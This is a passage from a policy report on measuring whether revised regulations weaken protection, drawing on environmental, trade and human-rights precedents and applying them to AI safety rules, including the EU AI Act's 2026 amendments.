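The trouble was that the stricter limit would have brought lighter duties. In 1990 Congress had sorted areas that missed the ozone limit into five classes, from Marginal to Extreme, with harsher compulsory measures for areas with dirtier air. The air had improved since then, so when the EPA sorted areas again under the new limit, many fell into a milder class. The EPA also planned to put 76 of the 122 areas that failed the new limit under an older, more flexible part of the Act.

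The Clean Air Act's anti-backsliding provision applies when the EPA relaxes an air quality standard, not when it tightens one. Areas that have not met the relaxed standard must keep controls "not less stringent" than before. The EPA reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have wanted controls to weaken when a standard became stricter. But it then let states drop several measures, including permits for new factories, penalties for areas that missed their final deadlines, and back-up plans in case progress stalled.

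The court ruled that all of these were controls and had to stay. The city of Baton Rouge had missed its 1999 deadline by 0.002 parts per million, which moved it up to the Severe class. Local businesses argued that under the new standard it belonged in the Marginal class and owed only Marginal duties. The judges called it "counterintuitive" that a stronger standard should entitle anyone to weaker regulation. They also ruled that the EPA could not drop penalties on the grounds that they were not yet due, because it could then change the standard just before each deadline and polluters would never have to pay.

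When the EPA and industry groups asked the court to reconsider, the EPA argued that nobody could convert one-hour readings exactly into eight-hour ones. The D.C. Circuit replied in *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) that this was why an approximation was necessary. The judges also saw a loophole in the industry's reading. If every tightening cancelled the old controls, the EPA could repeatedly tighten the standard by a tiny amount, and the delayed controls would never begin.

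The ruling let the EPA replace or even drop the old limit, but did not let it use a better goal to justify weaker means of reaching that goal. This protects people from a government that sets an ambitious target and then removes the measures needed to meet it. It also makes mistaken requirements permanent. The 2006 opinion says that even if the EPA found ozone far less harmful than previously believed, areas that missed the old limit would still have to carry out their back-up plans.

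AI regulators will face the same problem when they replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds. Nobody can convert 10^25 operations exactly into a score on a set of tests. But reviewers could test models trained with about 10^25 operations when the baseline policy began, and use their scores as the equivalent of 0.09 for ozone. A new threshold below those scores would expand coverage. Under the South Coast approach, the government still could not use that gain to offset dropping the duty to report incidents.

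The range of gains that reviewers may count against a loss matters at least as much as the test's wording. California can offset a looser limit on one pollutant with a stricter limit on another within its vehicle standards, and EU countries can offset losses with gains anywhere in their law on temporary work. For AI, it might be sensible to let gains offset losses only among measures against the same danger. Better testing of whether models help people make bioweapons could then make up for a weaker rule on that risk, but not for leaving a developer's most powerful models easy to steal.

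### Giving each policy a score

Unlike these judges, anyone who builds a numerical index has to say how much a lost safeguard is worth. The best-known index for regulation is the Environmental Policy Stringency index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Enrico Botta and Tomasz Koźluk built the first version in 2014. A 2022 revision covers 40 countries from 1990 to 2020 and scores 13 kinds of policy, including carbon taxes, limits on sulphur from power stations, and public spending on clean-energy research.

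Each policy gets a score from 0 to 6, where 0 means the country has no such policy. To set the steps in between, the statisticians take every case where a country has the policy, find the 10th and 90th percentiles, and divide the range between them into five equal parts. They combine the scores within three groups (market-based policies, other rules, and support for technology) and then average the groups.

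This method makes the index easy to check, but the weights depend partly on how many policies each group happens to contain. Six policies share the market-based group and four share the group of other rules, so a carbon tax counts for one eighteenth of the total and a limit on sulphur in diesel counts for one twelfth, or 50% more. Few climate economists would choose those weights. The steps also depend on what other countries do. If the statisticians recalculated them after many countries had raised their carbon taxes, an unchanged tax could get a lower score.

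Botta and Koźluk checked their scores against other measures, including a World Economic Forum survey of business executives on how strict their country's environmental rules are. The results agreed reasonably well, so the index can probably distinguish a strict country from a lax one. But broad agreement across dozens of countries does not show that the index can detect the much smaller differences between one country's policy this year and last year, which is necessary for applying a no-backsliding rule. The index also leaves out water, waste and wildlife, and scores the rules as written, however badly a country enforces them.

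No published index appears to score how strict national AI safety rules are, and the nearest ones measure other things. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index rates how well prepared governments are to use AI in public services, so a country with no safety law could score very well. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, scores countries on AI and democratic values using about a dozen questions, giving one point for yes, half a point for partly, and none for no. A country gets as much credit for endorsing the OECD's AI principles as for having an independent body to oversee AI, and raising a compute threshold tenfold would not change its answer to either question.

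A stringency index for AI would also have fewer measurable inputs than the OECD's. Independence, access to models and the quality of tests have no units, so experts would have to assign most of the scores as ranks.

### The same scores with different weights

Suppose reviewers have rated an old policy and a new one from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. The new policy covers fewer models but has better testing and much stronger enforcement.

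| | Scope | Testing | Enforcement | Sum with equal weights | Average with half the weight on scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3.0 |
| New policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 2.75 |

With equal weights, the new policy wins by 9 to 8. If scope gets half the weight and the other two criteria get a quarter each, the old policy wins by 3.0 to 2.75. The reviewers therefore reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on every rank. When testing and enforcement share the remaining weight equally, the old policy wins once scope has more than three sevenths of the total, about 43 percent. It is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to justify giving scope 40 percent of the weight but rule out 45.

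Equal weights are a choice like any other, even though they look neutral. Whoever draws up the list of dimensions can still double the weight of one by splitting it in two.

Adding the ranks also assumes that the steps between them are equal, but an ordinal scale shows only their order. The reviewers might decide that their scope scale is too coarse and insert two extra levels between 2 and 4 that neither policy occupies. The old policy's scope rank would then rise from 4 to 6 and its sum from 8 to 10, putting it ahead of the new policy's 9. The overall result would reverse even though neither policy had changed and their order on every dimension was the same.

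Relabelling all three scales in the same way could not produce this reversal. Across the three dimensions, the old policy has a 4 and two 2s, while the new one has a 4, a 3 and a 2, so the new policy has the higher total under any labels that keep the order. But using the same labels on every scale assumes that a 4 for scope is worth exactly as much as a 4 for enforcement, and a ranking gives no reason to believe that.

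### When the parts multiply

Adding up scores for the parts of a safety policy has a more basic flaw, which better weights would not fix. An additive score gives a law full credit for covering every model in the country, even if the law protects nobody because no one enforces or obeys it.

A policy stops a dangerous AI model only if the law covers the model, the tests reveal the danger, and the authority acts on the result. If these three steps are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a rough estimate of the share of dangerous models the policy stops.

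| | Covered | Danger found | Authority acts | Average of the three | Share stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy X | 90% | 80% | 5% | 58% | 3.6% |
| Policy Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

X has the higher average, but Y stops more than three times as many dangerous models. Multiplication also shows where an improvement would help most. Raising the chance of action under X from 5 to 10 percent would double the protection, while raising coverage from 90 to 95 percent would increase it by only about a twentieth.

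But the multiplication may be wrong too, because some developers fix a dangerous model without being forced. Suppose half of them do so whenever a test reveals a problem, and the authority has to deal only with the rest. The chance that somebody acts on a problem found by a test then rises from 5 to 52.5 percent under X and from 50 to 75 percent under Y. X stops 38 percent of dangerous models and Y stops 19 percent, which makes X twice as good.

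The comparison therefore depends on how many developers comply voluntarily, which reviewers can't learn from the text of either law. They could learn something about it from past cases where a test found a problem and the authority had no power to intervene. At the least, they should give little weight to a wide scope or a thorough test when a bad result has almost no consequences.

### Risk as a common unit

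If reviewers could convert every part of a policy into the amount of risk it removes, they would not need to choose weights for scope or fines. Nuclear regulators work partly in this way. When the operator of an American reactor asks to change its licence, the regulator can consider how much the change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and it treats an increase of less than one in a million as very small. Those calculations draw on decades of records of how often pumps, valves and backup generators fail.

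No such records exist for AI disasters, and informed people disagree widely about the chances. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion between the groups did little to narrow the gap.

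You can compare two policies without knowing the overall level of risk. Suppose that, without any policy, AI-assisted bioweapons have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in the next ten years, and the theft of a powerful model has a 1 percent chance. The old policy would prevent 60 percent of the bioweapon disasters and 20 percent of the theft disasters. The new policy would prevent 40 percent of the bioweapon disasters and 70 percent of the theft disasters.

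| | Bioweapon risk left | Theft risk left | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| New policy | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

If the disasters are equally bad, the new policy is slightly better. Someone who thinks both dangers are ten times smaller would reach the same verdict, because every figure in the table would shrink by the same factor. The verdict depends on the ratio between the dangers, and the old policy is better if bioweapons are more than two and a half times as likely to cause a disaster as theft. So experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree about a revision, as long as they roughly agree about which dangers are worse.

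The shares prevented are a bigger problem, because nobody has measured what fraction of bioweapon disasters a testing duty prevents, and a government could easily commission a model that gives the figures it wants. AI risk probably can't be estimated well enough to produce a score that other countries should have to accept. Rough estimates are still worth publishing when a government trades one safeguard for another. If the case for a revision depends on outside tests catching 90 percent of dangerous models, critics can check how many the tests catch now.

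### Keeping the weights honest

The simplest defence against convenient weights is to fix them before anyone has drafted a revision. Each country could publish its weights with its first policy, when it would not yet know which parts it would later want to loosen. That would make it harder to choose weights that favoured itself. But governments can exploit fixed weights. If testing counts for half the score, a minister can add undemanding testing duties to offset cuts elsewhere. Fixed weights also go out of date. Weights set in 2023 might have given no weight to security for models that companies keep for internal use.

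Reviewers can also agree on a range of weights instead of exact ones. They then announce a verdict only if every combination within the range gives the same one. Because a weighted average changes in a straight line as the weights change, they need to check only the most extreme combinations. The table shows this check for the old policy, with ranks 4, 2 and 2, and the new one, with ranks 2, 3 and 4. Positive differences favour the new policy.

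| Range for each weight | Lowest difference | Highest difference | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one third | +0.33 | +0.33 | New policy stronger |
| 25% to 40% | +0.05 | +0.65 | New policy stronger |
| 20% to 50% | −0.30 | +0.90 | None |
| 0% to 100% | −2.00 | +2.00 | None |

The last row is in effect the dominance test, since a policy can score higher under every possible weighting only if it is at least as strong on each dimension. The first row is an ordinary index. Negotiators can choose any range of weights in between. A narrower range settles more comparisons but requires more agreement about what matters.

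A range of weights also helps when the steps on a scale are unequal, because stretching a scale has the same effect as raising its weight. The verdict in the second row would disappear if the fall in scope were worth 2.2 steps instead of 2, because the lowest difference would then be −0.03. Reviewers should therefore publish the margin as well as the result. They should also repeat the calculation with a multiplicative score, since agreement among additive scores proves little if the parts of the policy depend on each other.

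The parties would still have to agree on which weights are reasonable. Each could propose a set, and the range for each dimension would run from the lowest proposed weight to the highest. But a government wanting to avoid an unfavourable verdict could propose putting all the weight on fines, which would widen the ranges until almost no comparison gave a result. Dropping the few most extreme proposals for each dimension would prevent one government from doing this alone, though a group of governments could still do so.

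## Expert review panels and the burden of proof

For some revisions, neither a dominance test nor a range of weights shows whether the new policy is stronger or weaker. An agreement can send these cases to a panel of experts, who can find facts that the legal texts don't contain. The panel's answer depends on how the agreement words the question, its voting rule, and which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

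### What to ask a panel

The hypothetical revision at the start of this report covered internal models and added outside tests, but raised the compute threshold tenfold and cut the maximum fine. A panel could start with facts about coverage. It would list the models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and two honest panels should produce much the same list. It would then find out how many people use those models and have the most capable ones tested.

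A panel could also rank the old and new policies on each dimension. This takes more judgement. For example, the panel might have to decide whether an outside laboratory with three weeks of access is a better safeguard than a developer testing its own model for six months. People who have run such tests are well placed to judge this.

An agreement could go further and have experts judge whether the new policy as a whole protects people as well as the old one. They would then have to decide how much lost fines matter relative to better tests, even if they never write those weights down. Their knowledge of AI qualifies them better to estimate what each safeguard does than to decide which dangers a country should care about most. If a panel publishes its facts and rankings separately from its overall judgement, a government that rejects the judgement can still use the rest.

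### Britain's environmental watchdog

Section 20 of Britain's *Environment Act 2021* requires a minister who introduces a bill containing new environmental law to tell Parliament either that the bill will not reduce the protection provided by "any existing environmental law", or that the minister can't say so but wants to proceed anyway. Existing law includes laws not yet in force. The minister may take into account that a different kind of rule could protect the environment equally well.

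In March 2025 Angela Rayner, then housing secretary, gave the first assurance for the Planning and Infrastructure Bill. The bill would let developers pay a levy towards conservation plans instead of dealing with some harm to wildlife project by project. The Office for Environmental Protection, a public watchdog, disagreed in its letter of 2 May, *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025). The watchdog's chair, Glenys Stacey, wrote that the provisions "are a regression".

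The Office compared the bill with the existing rules clause by clause. Under the existing rules, officials could approve a project only after establishing that it would not harm the integrity of a protected site, and courts required them to remove all reasonable scientific doubt. Under the bill, conservation measures only had to be "likely to be sufficient to outweigh" the harm. Those measures could come years later and in another place, and officials would assume that all of them would happen. In an extreme case, a developer could destroy a protected site in exchange for improvements elsewhere.

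The Office accepted that the new system might be good for nature overall, but it was judging legal protection. It had made the same distinction in 2023, over a plan to loosen rules on development and water quality. Stacey wrote then that people could judge the environmental results over time, but the regression in law was certain. The Office for Environmental Protection's *Proposed changes to laws on developments will weaken environmental protections, warns OEP* asked ministers to correct what they had told Parliament.

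The government changed the 2025 bill. On 17 July the housing minister, Pennycook, sent the Office for Environmental Protection amendments that he said addressed its points (*Nature Restoration Fund*, 2025). In the Office's second letter, dated the same day and also titled *Planning and Infrastructure Bill* (2025), Stacey wrote that the bill would still lower protection "in some respects", but that "in the round" the new safeguards made a good outcome more likely and substantially allayed the Office's concerns.

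In November a member of the House of Lords asked why the government had not switched to the other statement. Baroness Taylor (2025), in *Planning*, answered that the bill would not reduce "overall levels of environmental protection". Section 20 does not contain the word "overall", but it allows for different kinds of rules, which gives the government an argument for reading it that way. The Office's July letter and Taylor's answer are compatible if the letter describes losses on particular dimensions and Taylor was counting gains elsewhere against them.

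No court settled which reading was right. The campaign group Wild Justice challenged Rayner's statement, but on 7 November the High Court held that it could not review what a minister tells Parliament about a bill. This account comes from *Challenge to Planning and Infrastructure Bill Statement Not Justiciable, High Court Rules* (2025), published by FTB Chambers, whose barristers represented the government. The Office could not block the bill and had no court ruling to support it, yet it got most of what it asked for in eleven weeks. It probably helped that the bill was still before Parliament and that the Office had proposed a fix for each main loss. An AI panel that saw only finished laws would find it harder to get changes made.

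### The panel on Guatemala's labour laws

In August 2011 the United States asked for an arbitration panel to decide whether Guatemala had breached the labour chapter of their trade agreement. To rule that it had, the panel would have to find that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws, that the failures formed a lasting or repeated pattern, and that the pattern affected trade.

The evidence in *In the Matter of Guatemala* (Banks, Posner and Ramírez Hernández, 2017) came largely from workers who feared reprisals, so the United States removed their names from the statements. The three panellists could do little to check this evidence, because they could not compel either government to produce documents and the rules did not provide for witnesses at the hearing. They did not reject anonymous evidence altogether, but looked for other evidence to support it and often found too little.

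To prove a trade effect, the United States had to show only that some employer engaged in trade had gained a competitive advantage, which the panel could infer from the circumstances. The panel rejected Guatemala's argument that the United States had to show a change in prices or trade flows, since such proof would often be impossible. Even so, it found an advantage at only one company, the garment maker Avandia, where the failure to enforce court orders had removed the risk that employees would organise. At another garment maker, Fribo, fifteen unlawfully dismissed workers got their jobs back about three months after a court ordered it, seven of them without back pay. The panel found no advantage there because it had no evidence of how this had affected the union.

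*The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report* (2017) reproduces the panel's conclusion that Guatemala had failed to secure compliance with court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. The panel accepted for the sake of argument that these failures together formed a recurring course of inaction, but Guatemala still won because the United States had not shown that this course affected trade. The failure at Avandia did affect trade, but a single failure was not a recurring course of inaction.

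The case took almost six years, partly because the two governments suspended it until September 2014. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has a faster procedure, which gives arbitrators 30 days to rule when one side retaliates because the two sides' environmental, labour or subsidy rules have diverged (Collins, 2021, *Standing the Test of Time*). Under the same agreement, a panel of experts handles claims that one side has weakened its labour or environmental protection, and the other side may retaliate if the panel finds a breach. *When Internal Politics Meet External Duties* explains that in most of the EU's other trade agreements, such panels can only make recommendations, and nobody follows up on compliance.

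### Why Paris reviewers may not judge a pledge

The expert teams under the Paris climate agreement have a much narrower job. Under rules that the parties adopted in 2018 and the UNFCCC published, they check whether a country's report follows the reporting rules and consider its progress towards its own pledge. They may not make "political judgments" or review whether the pledge, the indicators for tracking it or the country's domestic actions are adequate. The review must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and must respect national sovereignty.

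Governments had already disagreed about this before the Paris conference. Some wanted the UN to scrutinise the first pledges in advance and challenge inadequate ones, but countries including China and India vetoed the idea, according to a WWF adviser quoted in IEMA's *Negotiators disagree over scrutiny of climate pledges*. In an interview published by the research institute SEI, Harro van Asselt recalls that a group of developing countries, including China and India, opposed even a workshop on the pledges at the 2014 Lima conference. They argued that earlier decisions gave no basis for such a review. According to a briefing from the advocacy network TWN, they also thought a review would prejudice the coming negotiations, in which richer countries wanted the pledges to cover only emission cuts.

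The procedural dispute reflected a serious disagreement about how much each country owes, given its wealth and past emissions. A panel has to settle that question before it can call a climate pledge inadequate. A panel applying a no-backsliding rule would not, because it would compare a country only with its own earlier policy. Governments might therefore let a panel judge whether a policy is stronger or weaker than the last one, even if they would not let it judge whether the policy is adequate. They could still object to outsiders inspecting security matters or second-guessing a parliament.

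The Paris rules are due for review, and C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) suggests that the parties look again at how countries report progress towards their pledges. Clearer reporting would help outsiders compare pledges even if the official reviewers still could not.

### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the Commission supervise general-purpose models. The Commission selects the members, who need current scientific or technical expertise and must be independent of AI developers. An implementing regulation of March 2025 allows up to 60 members, with renewable two-year terms. They must not take instructions from anyone and must declare their interests publicly.

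The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert" warning the Commission that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk although nobody has classified it that way. The Commission may then investigate. The panel can also help design tests, advise on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

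If the Commission raised its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, the panel could advise against the change. It could also issue alerts about dangerous models that the new threshold no longer covered, which would be strong evidence that the policy had become weaker. But the Act does not require the panel to compare a new rule with an old one, and the Commission could ignore its advice.

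The panel would also be a poor judge in a dispute with other countries, however good its members, because the Commission would have chosen the people reviewing its own decision. The panel's technical findings could still help an international panel, which would then need less testing capacity of its own.

### How far experts agree

Panels are more convincing if another group of experts would have reached the same answer. Researchers measure this with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

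κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each call half of 100 changes "weaker". If they chose at random, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Experts often do no better than that when they classify political texts. The political scientists Slava Mikhaylov, Michael Laver and Kenneth Benoit asked trained coders to sort sentences from party manifestos into policy categories, and in 2012 reported chance-corrected agreement below 0.5. Their coders had dozens of categories to choose from, whereas a reviewer may only have to say whether a fine went up, which is easy, or whether a testing duty became stronger, which is harder. No published study appears to measure agreement on the strength of AI safety laws.

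Reviewers can also disagree because they use the scale differently. One may give a 4 out of 5 to almost any law that requires outside testing, while another reserves a 4 for laws that have stopped a model. V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' democracy, usually has at least five experts answer each question that calls for judgement. It also has experts rate invented countries, which helps its statisticians estimate how strict each expert is. A panel reviewing AI policy could rate invented policies for the same purpose before seeing the disputed revision.

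Adding experts to a review panel helps if their mistakes are independent. If each expert is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 percent of the time on a panel of three and 84 percent on a panel of five. But experts who all rely on the same developer's test results may all make the same mistake, in which case five are hardly better than one.

### Three experts and two questions

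Voting can cause problems even when every expert is sensible. Suppose three experts judge a new policy, which passes only if it maintains both coverage and duties.

| | Coverage maintained? | Duties maintained? | Both maintained? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of experts can find that coverage survived, and a majority can find that the duties survived, while a majority also finds that they did not both survive. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can always give complete and consistent answers if it lets each expert hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all experts equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the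 votes on that question.

If the panel votes on coverage and duties separately and derives the conclusion from the results, the policy passes, although only Amina thinks it should. If the panel votes only on the conclusion, the policy fails two to one, but the majority can't tell the government what to repair, because Boris and Clara object to different things.

The two methods also lead to different mistakes. The table shows how often a panel of three would pass a policy if each expert judged each question correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others.

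| What is true | Separate votes | One vote on the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both maintained | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one maintained | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither maintained | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Voting on the conclusion lets fewer regressions through, but it rejects more than half of the policies that deserve to pass. This is because an expert has to get two questions right to recognise a good policy, which happens only 49 percent of the time. Voting on each question separately corrects some individual mistakes before the answers are combined.

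Separate votes can tempt experts to misreport their views. Boris thinks the policy is a regression because its duties are weaker. If he expects the others to vote as they do in the first table, he can get his preferred outcome by voting "no" on coverage as well. Requiring written reasons would make this harder, since he would have to say which models the new policy no longer covers.

Another remedy is to give each question to a specialist. If an engineer judges coverage correctly 90 percent of the time and a lawyer does as well on duties, they pass a good policy 81 percent of the time. But a government would have to influence only one of them to change the result. The panel could instead require unanimity before it finds that either coverage or duties survived. It would then catch the regression if Boris or Clara is right, but a single stubborn expert could block every revision.

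It seems best for the panel to hold separate votes, publish them with reasons, and then ask each expert for an overall conclusion as a check. If the two results still differ after further discussion, the disagreement is real, and the panel should report it instead of choosing the method that gives a clear answer. The agreement's burden of proof can then determine what happens to the policy.

### Appointment, capture and secrecy

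A panel is captured when its members serve the interests of those they are supposed to judge. This is a particular risk in AI because many of the people who understand advanced models best work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or hope to be hired by them. A ban on all such ties might leave a panel unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Panels could hear company scientists as witnesses without letting them vote.

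Governments can also try to choose friendly judges. In the Guatemala case, each side picked one member of the CAFTA-DR panel, and the chair came from Canada. Guatemala chose a replacement from Mexico when its first panellist resigned in 2015. The panel's decision was still unanimous, according to its *Presentation of the Final Report* (2017). Ministers also choose the chair of the British watchdog that contradicted them, so appointment by a government does not always produce loyalty.

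In the Paris Agreement reviews, the treaty's secretariat picks each team from a common roster of experts, who are nominated mostly by governments. Every team has one lead reviewer from a developed country and one from a developing country, and no team reviews the same country twice in a row. An AI agreement could draw names by lot and exclude nationals of the country under review. Suppose 8 of the 40 experts on a roster would vote however a certain government wanted. They would have a 9.6 percent chance of holding a majority on a random panel of three, and a 4.6 percent chance on a panel of five. If that government could choose the panel, it could guarantee itself a majority.

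Secrecy makes a panel's work harder to check. The United States marked one important worker statement in the Guatemala case as confidential, so Banks and colleagues could publish their conclusions about it but not their reasoning. The CAFTA-DR panel told both governments to destroy the pages of its initial report that contained more than thirty listed paragraphs. AI reviews will involve even more sensitive material, such as test results that show how to attack a hospital and statements from employees who could lose their jobs.

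A panel could put sensitive evidence in a restricted annex and publish its rankings, votes and as many of its reasons as it safely can. Security-cleared reviewers from several countries could check the annex. If a government refuses to show evidence even to these reviewers, it should not be allowed to rely on that evidence. This problem would arise immediately with the American policy of June 2026, because the list of models it covers is classified.

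### Who has to prove what

An agreement can put the burden of proof on the government that changed its policy, on the country that objects, or on each of them in turn.

| Rule | Who loses if nobody can produce the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The government must show that it has not weakened its policy | The government |
| The challenger must show that the policy is weaker | The challenger |
| The challenger shows an apparent loss, then the government must justify it | The challenger on the loss, the government on the justification |

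How much it matters who has the burden of proof depends on the standard of proof. The Guatemala panel asked whether each claim was more likely true than not. Under that standard, moving the burden changes the verdict only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. If the standard were 75 percent certainty, a challenger with the burden would lose unless the panel was at least 75 percent sure that protection had fallen, and a government with the burden would lose unless the panel was at least 75 percent sure that it had not. The verdict would then depend on who had the burden whenever the panel put the chance that protection had fallen between 25 and 75 percent, and many disputes about AI would probably be in that range.

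The government has most of the evidence, which is a reason to make it prove that nothing got weaker. But it would then have to defend every amendment, including the harmless ones, and a small country with only two AI specialists might need both for the paperwork. Rivals could also file objections just to slow it down. If the whole burden falls on the challenger instead, it has to argue without much of the evidence, because another country can read the new law but can't inspect the regulator's files or test a model that a company keeps in-house.

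The Guatemala panel divided the burden of proof for this reason. The United States had to prove that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws. Guatemala had to prove any claim that it had merely used its resources sensibly, because a foreign government would rarely know how Guatemala had made those decisions. The later trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada went further. Collins explains that it presumes a failure to meet a labour or environmental standard affects trade, unless the government responsible shows otherwise.

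The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights offers a fuller model for judging whether a loss is justified. It obliges governments to work progressively towards rights such as health, housing and education. The committee of 18 independent experts that monitors the covenant calls a step backwards a "retrogressive measure" and presumes that such measures are not allowed. Since 1990 it has held that a government must fully justify any deliberate one, taking into account all the rights in the covenant and the country's resources. Its 2007 guidance on social security lists what the committee would examine, including whether the government had considered alternatives, consulted the people affected, and obtained an independent review.

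The committee applied this approach in 2017 to the case of a family evicted from their home in Madrid. The regional authorities had sold nearly 3,000 public homes and other properties to a private company, citing the need to balance the budget. The committee found a violation, partly because Spain had not explained why it had to reduce public housing when an economic crisis had increased the need for it. The committee's views are not binding in the way a court judgment is. A government with better records might also have explained the same sale more persuasively.

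For AI, a challenger could make its initial case by showing that the new policy ranks lower than the old one on one listed dimension. Raising the compute threshold would be enough. The government would then have to show that the change was a recalibration, and provide tests of the models it wants to exempt.

A new policy that fails the panel's review may still be justified, for example by a sudden shortage of evaluators. The panel could record the change as a justified regression with an end date, and keep the old policy as the baseline in the meantime.

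### Reporting that two policies are incomparable

A panel that can't rank two policies should report that they are incomparable. Reporting "no regression found" would be misleading, since the government could quote it as approval. The main findings for the invented revision would fit in a short table.

| Part | Finding | Smallest repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Stronger, because it covers internal models | None needed |
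| Compute threshold | Weaker, unless tests show the exempted models are safe | Return to 10^25 |
| Testing | Stronger, because outsiders test the models | None needed |
| Enforcement | Weaker, because the maximum fine fell from 6 to 2 percent | Restore 6 percent |

The repairs may be the most useful part, as they were in the British case. If both were made, the new policy would be stronger than the old one in some respects and weaker in none, so nobody would need to weigh fines against tests. The government may refuse to make them because it revised the policy in order to raise the threshold, but the other parties would then know what they are arguing about.

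The panel should also list the models for which the new policy adds or removes duties, and publish how each expert voted. If the experts give an overall judgement, they should name the assumption it depends on. They might write that the new policy protects people better if outside laboratories find at least twice as many dangerous models as the developers did. Reviewers could check the laboratories' record two years later.

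Whether an incomparable policy breaches the agreement depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty forbids only policies that are weaker overall, the parties need to agree beforehand who wins when the experts can't tell whether a policy is weaker.

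## The EU's 2026 amendments as a test case

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, and readers of the same text disagreed about whether the Act had become weaker. The EU is not a state, but its regulations bind companies and governments in all 27 member countries, and it signs treaties in its own name, so the case raises the same question as a change in national policy. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the largest group of duties in the AI Act would have started.

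Those duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and policing. Annex I lists product laws, including those on toys and medical devices. AI in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Organisations that use the systems have lighter duties.

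### The changes by dimension

The table lists the main changes, with article numbers from the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The marks compare the new text, including its start dates, with the 2024 Act. "Disputed" means that whether the change makes the Act stronger or weaker depends on facts nobody has yet or on what one wants to protect.

| Dimension | Change | Articles | Mark |
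| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 5(1)(ba), (bb) | Stronger |
| Scope | Narrower "safety component" | 3(14), 6(1a)–(1c) | Disputed |
| Scope | Machinery moved to its own sectoral law | Annex I | Disputed |
| Duties | High-risk duties start 16 or 12 months later | 113, 111(2) | Weaker |
| Duties | Softer duty to train staff in AI | 4 | Weaker |
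| Duties | Less information in the public register | Annex VIII | Weaker |
| Duties | Simplified documents for more companies | 11(1), 63 | Disputed |
| Duties | Wider permission to use sensitive data against bias | 4a | Disputed |
| Enforcement | New powers for the AI Office | 75–75d | Stronger |
| Enforcement | Lower maximum fines for mid-sized companies | 99(6a) | Weaker |

The amendments leave the compute threshold of 10^25 operations and the main duties for general-purpose models as they were.

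The new bans cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. A developer breaks them if its system exists to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

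The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal offices. They can also impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day. National authorities, however, may no longer act directly against these developers. They can ask the Office to step in, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. The amended Act promises the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget.

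From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

Developers who decide that their system is not high-risk, even though it serves one of the sensitive uses, have to declare this in the register, a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish the declaration. It estimated that this would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). Parliament and the member states kept the declaration but dropped two entries, which ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies as the countries where the system is available and the developer's reasons for the exemption. Journalists can therefore no longer look up those reasons, though officials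 can still ask for them.

"Small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover, may now use the simplified documents already available to smaller firms. Their maximum fine for most breaches also falls, from the higher of €15 million or 3 percent of turnover to the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million. Fines for breaking the bans stay the same.

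### A delay that outlasts its end date

The duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

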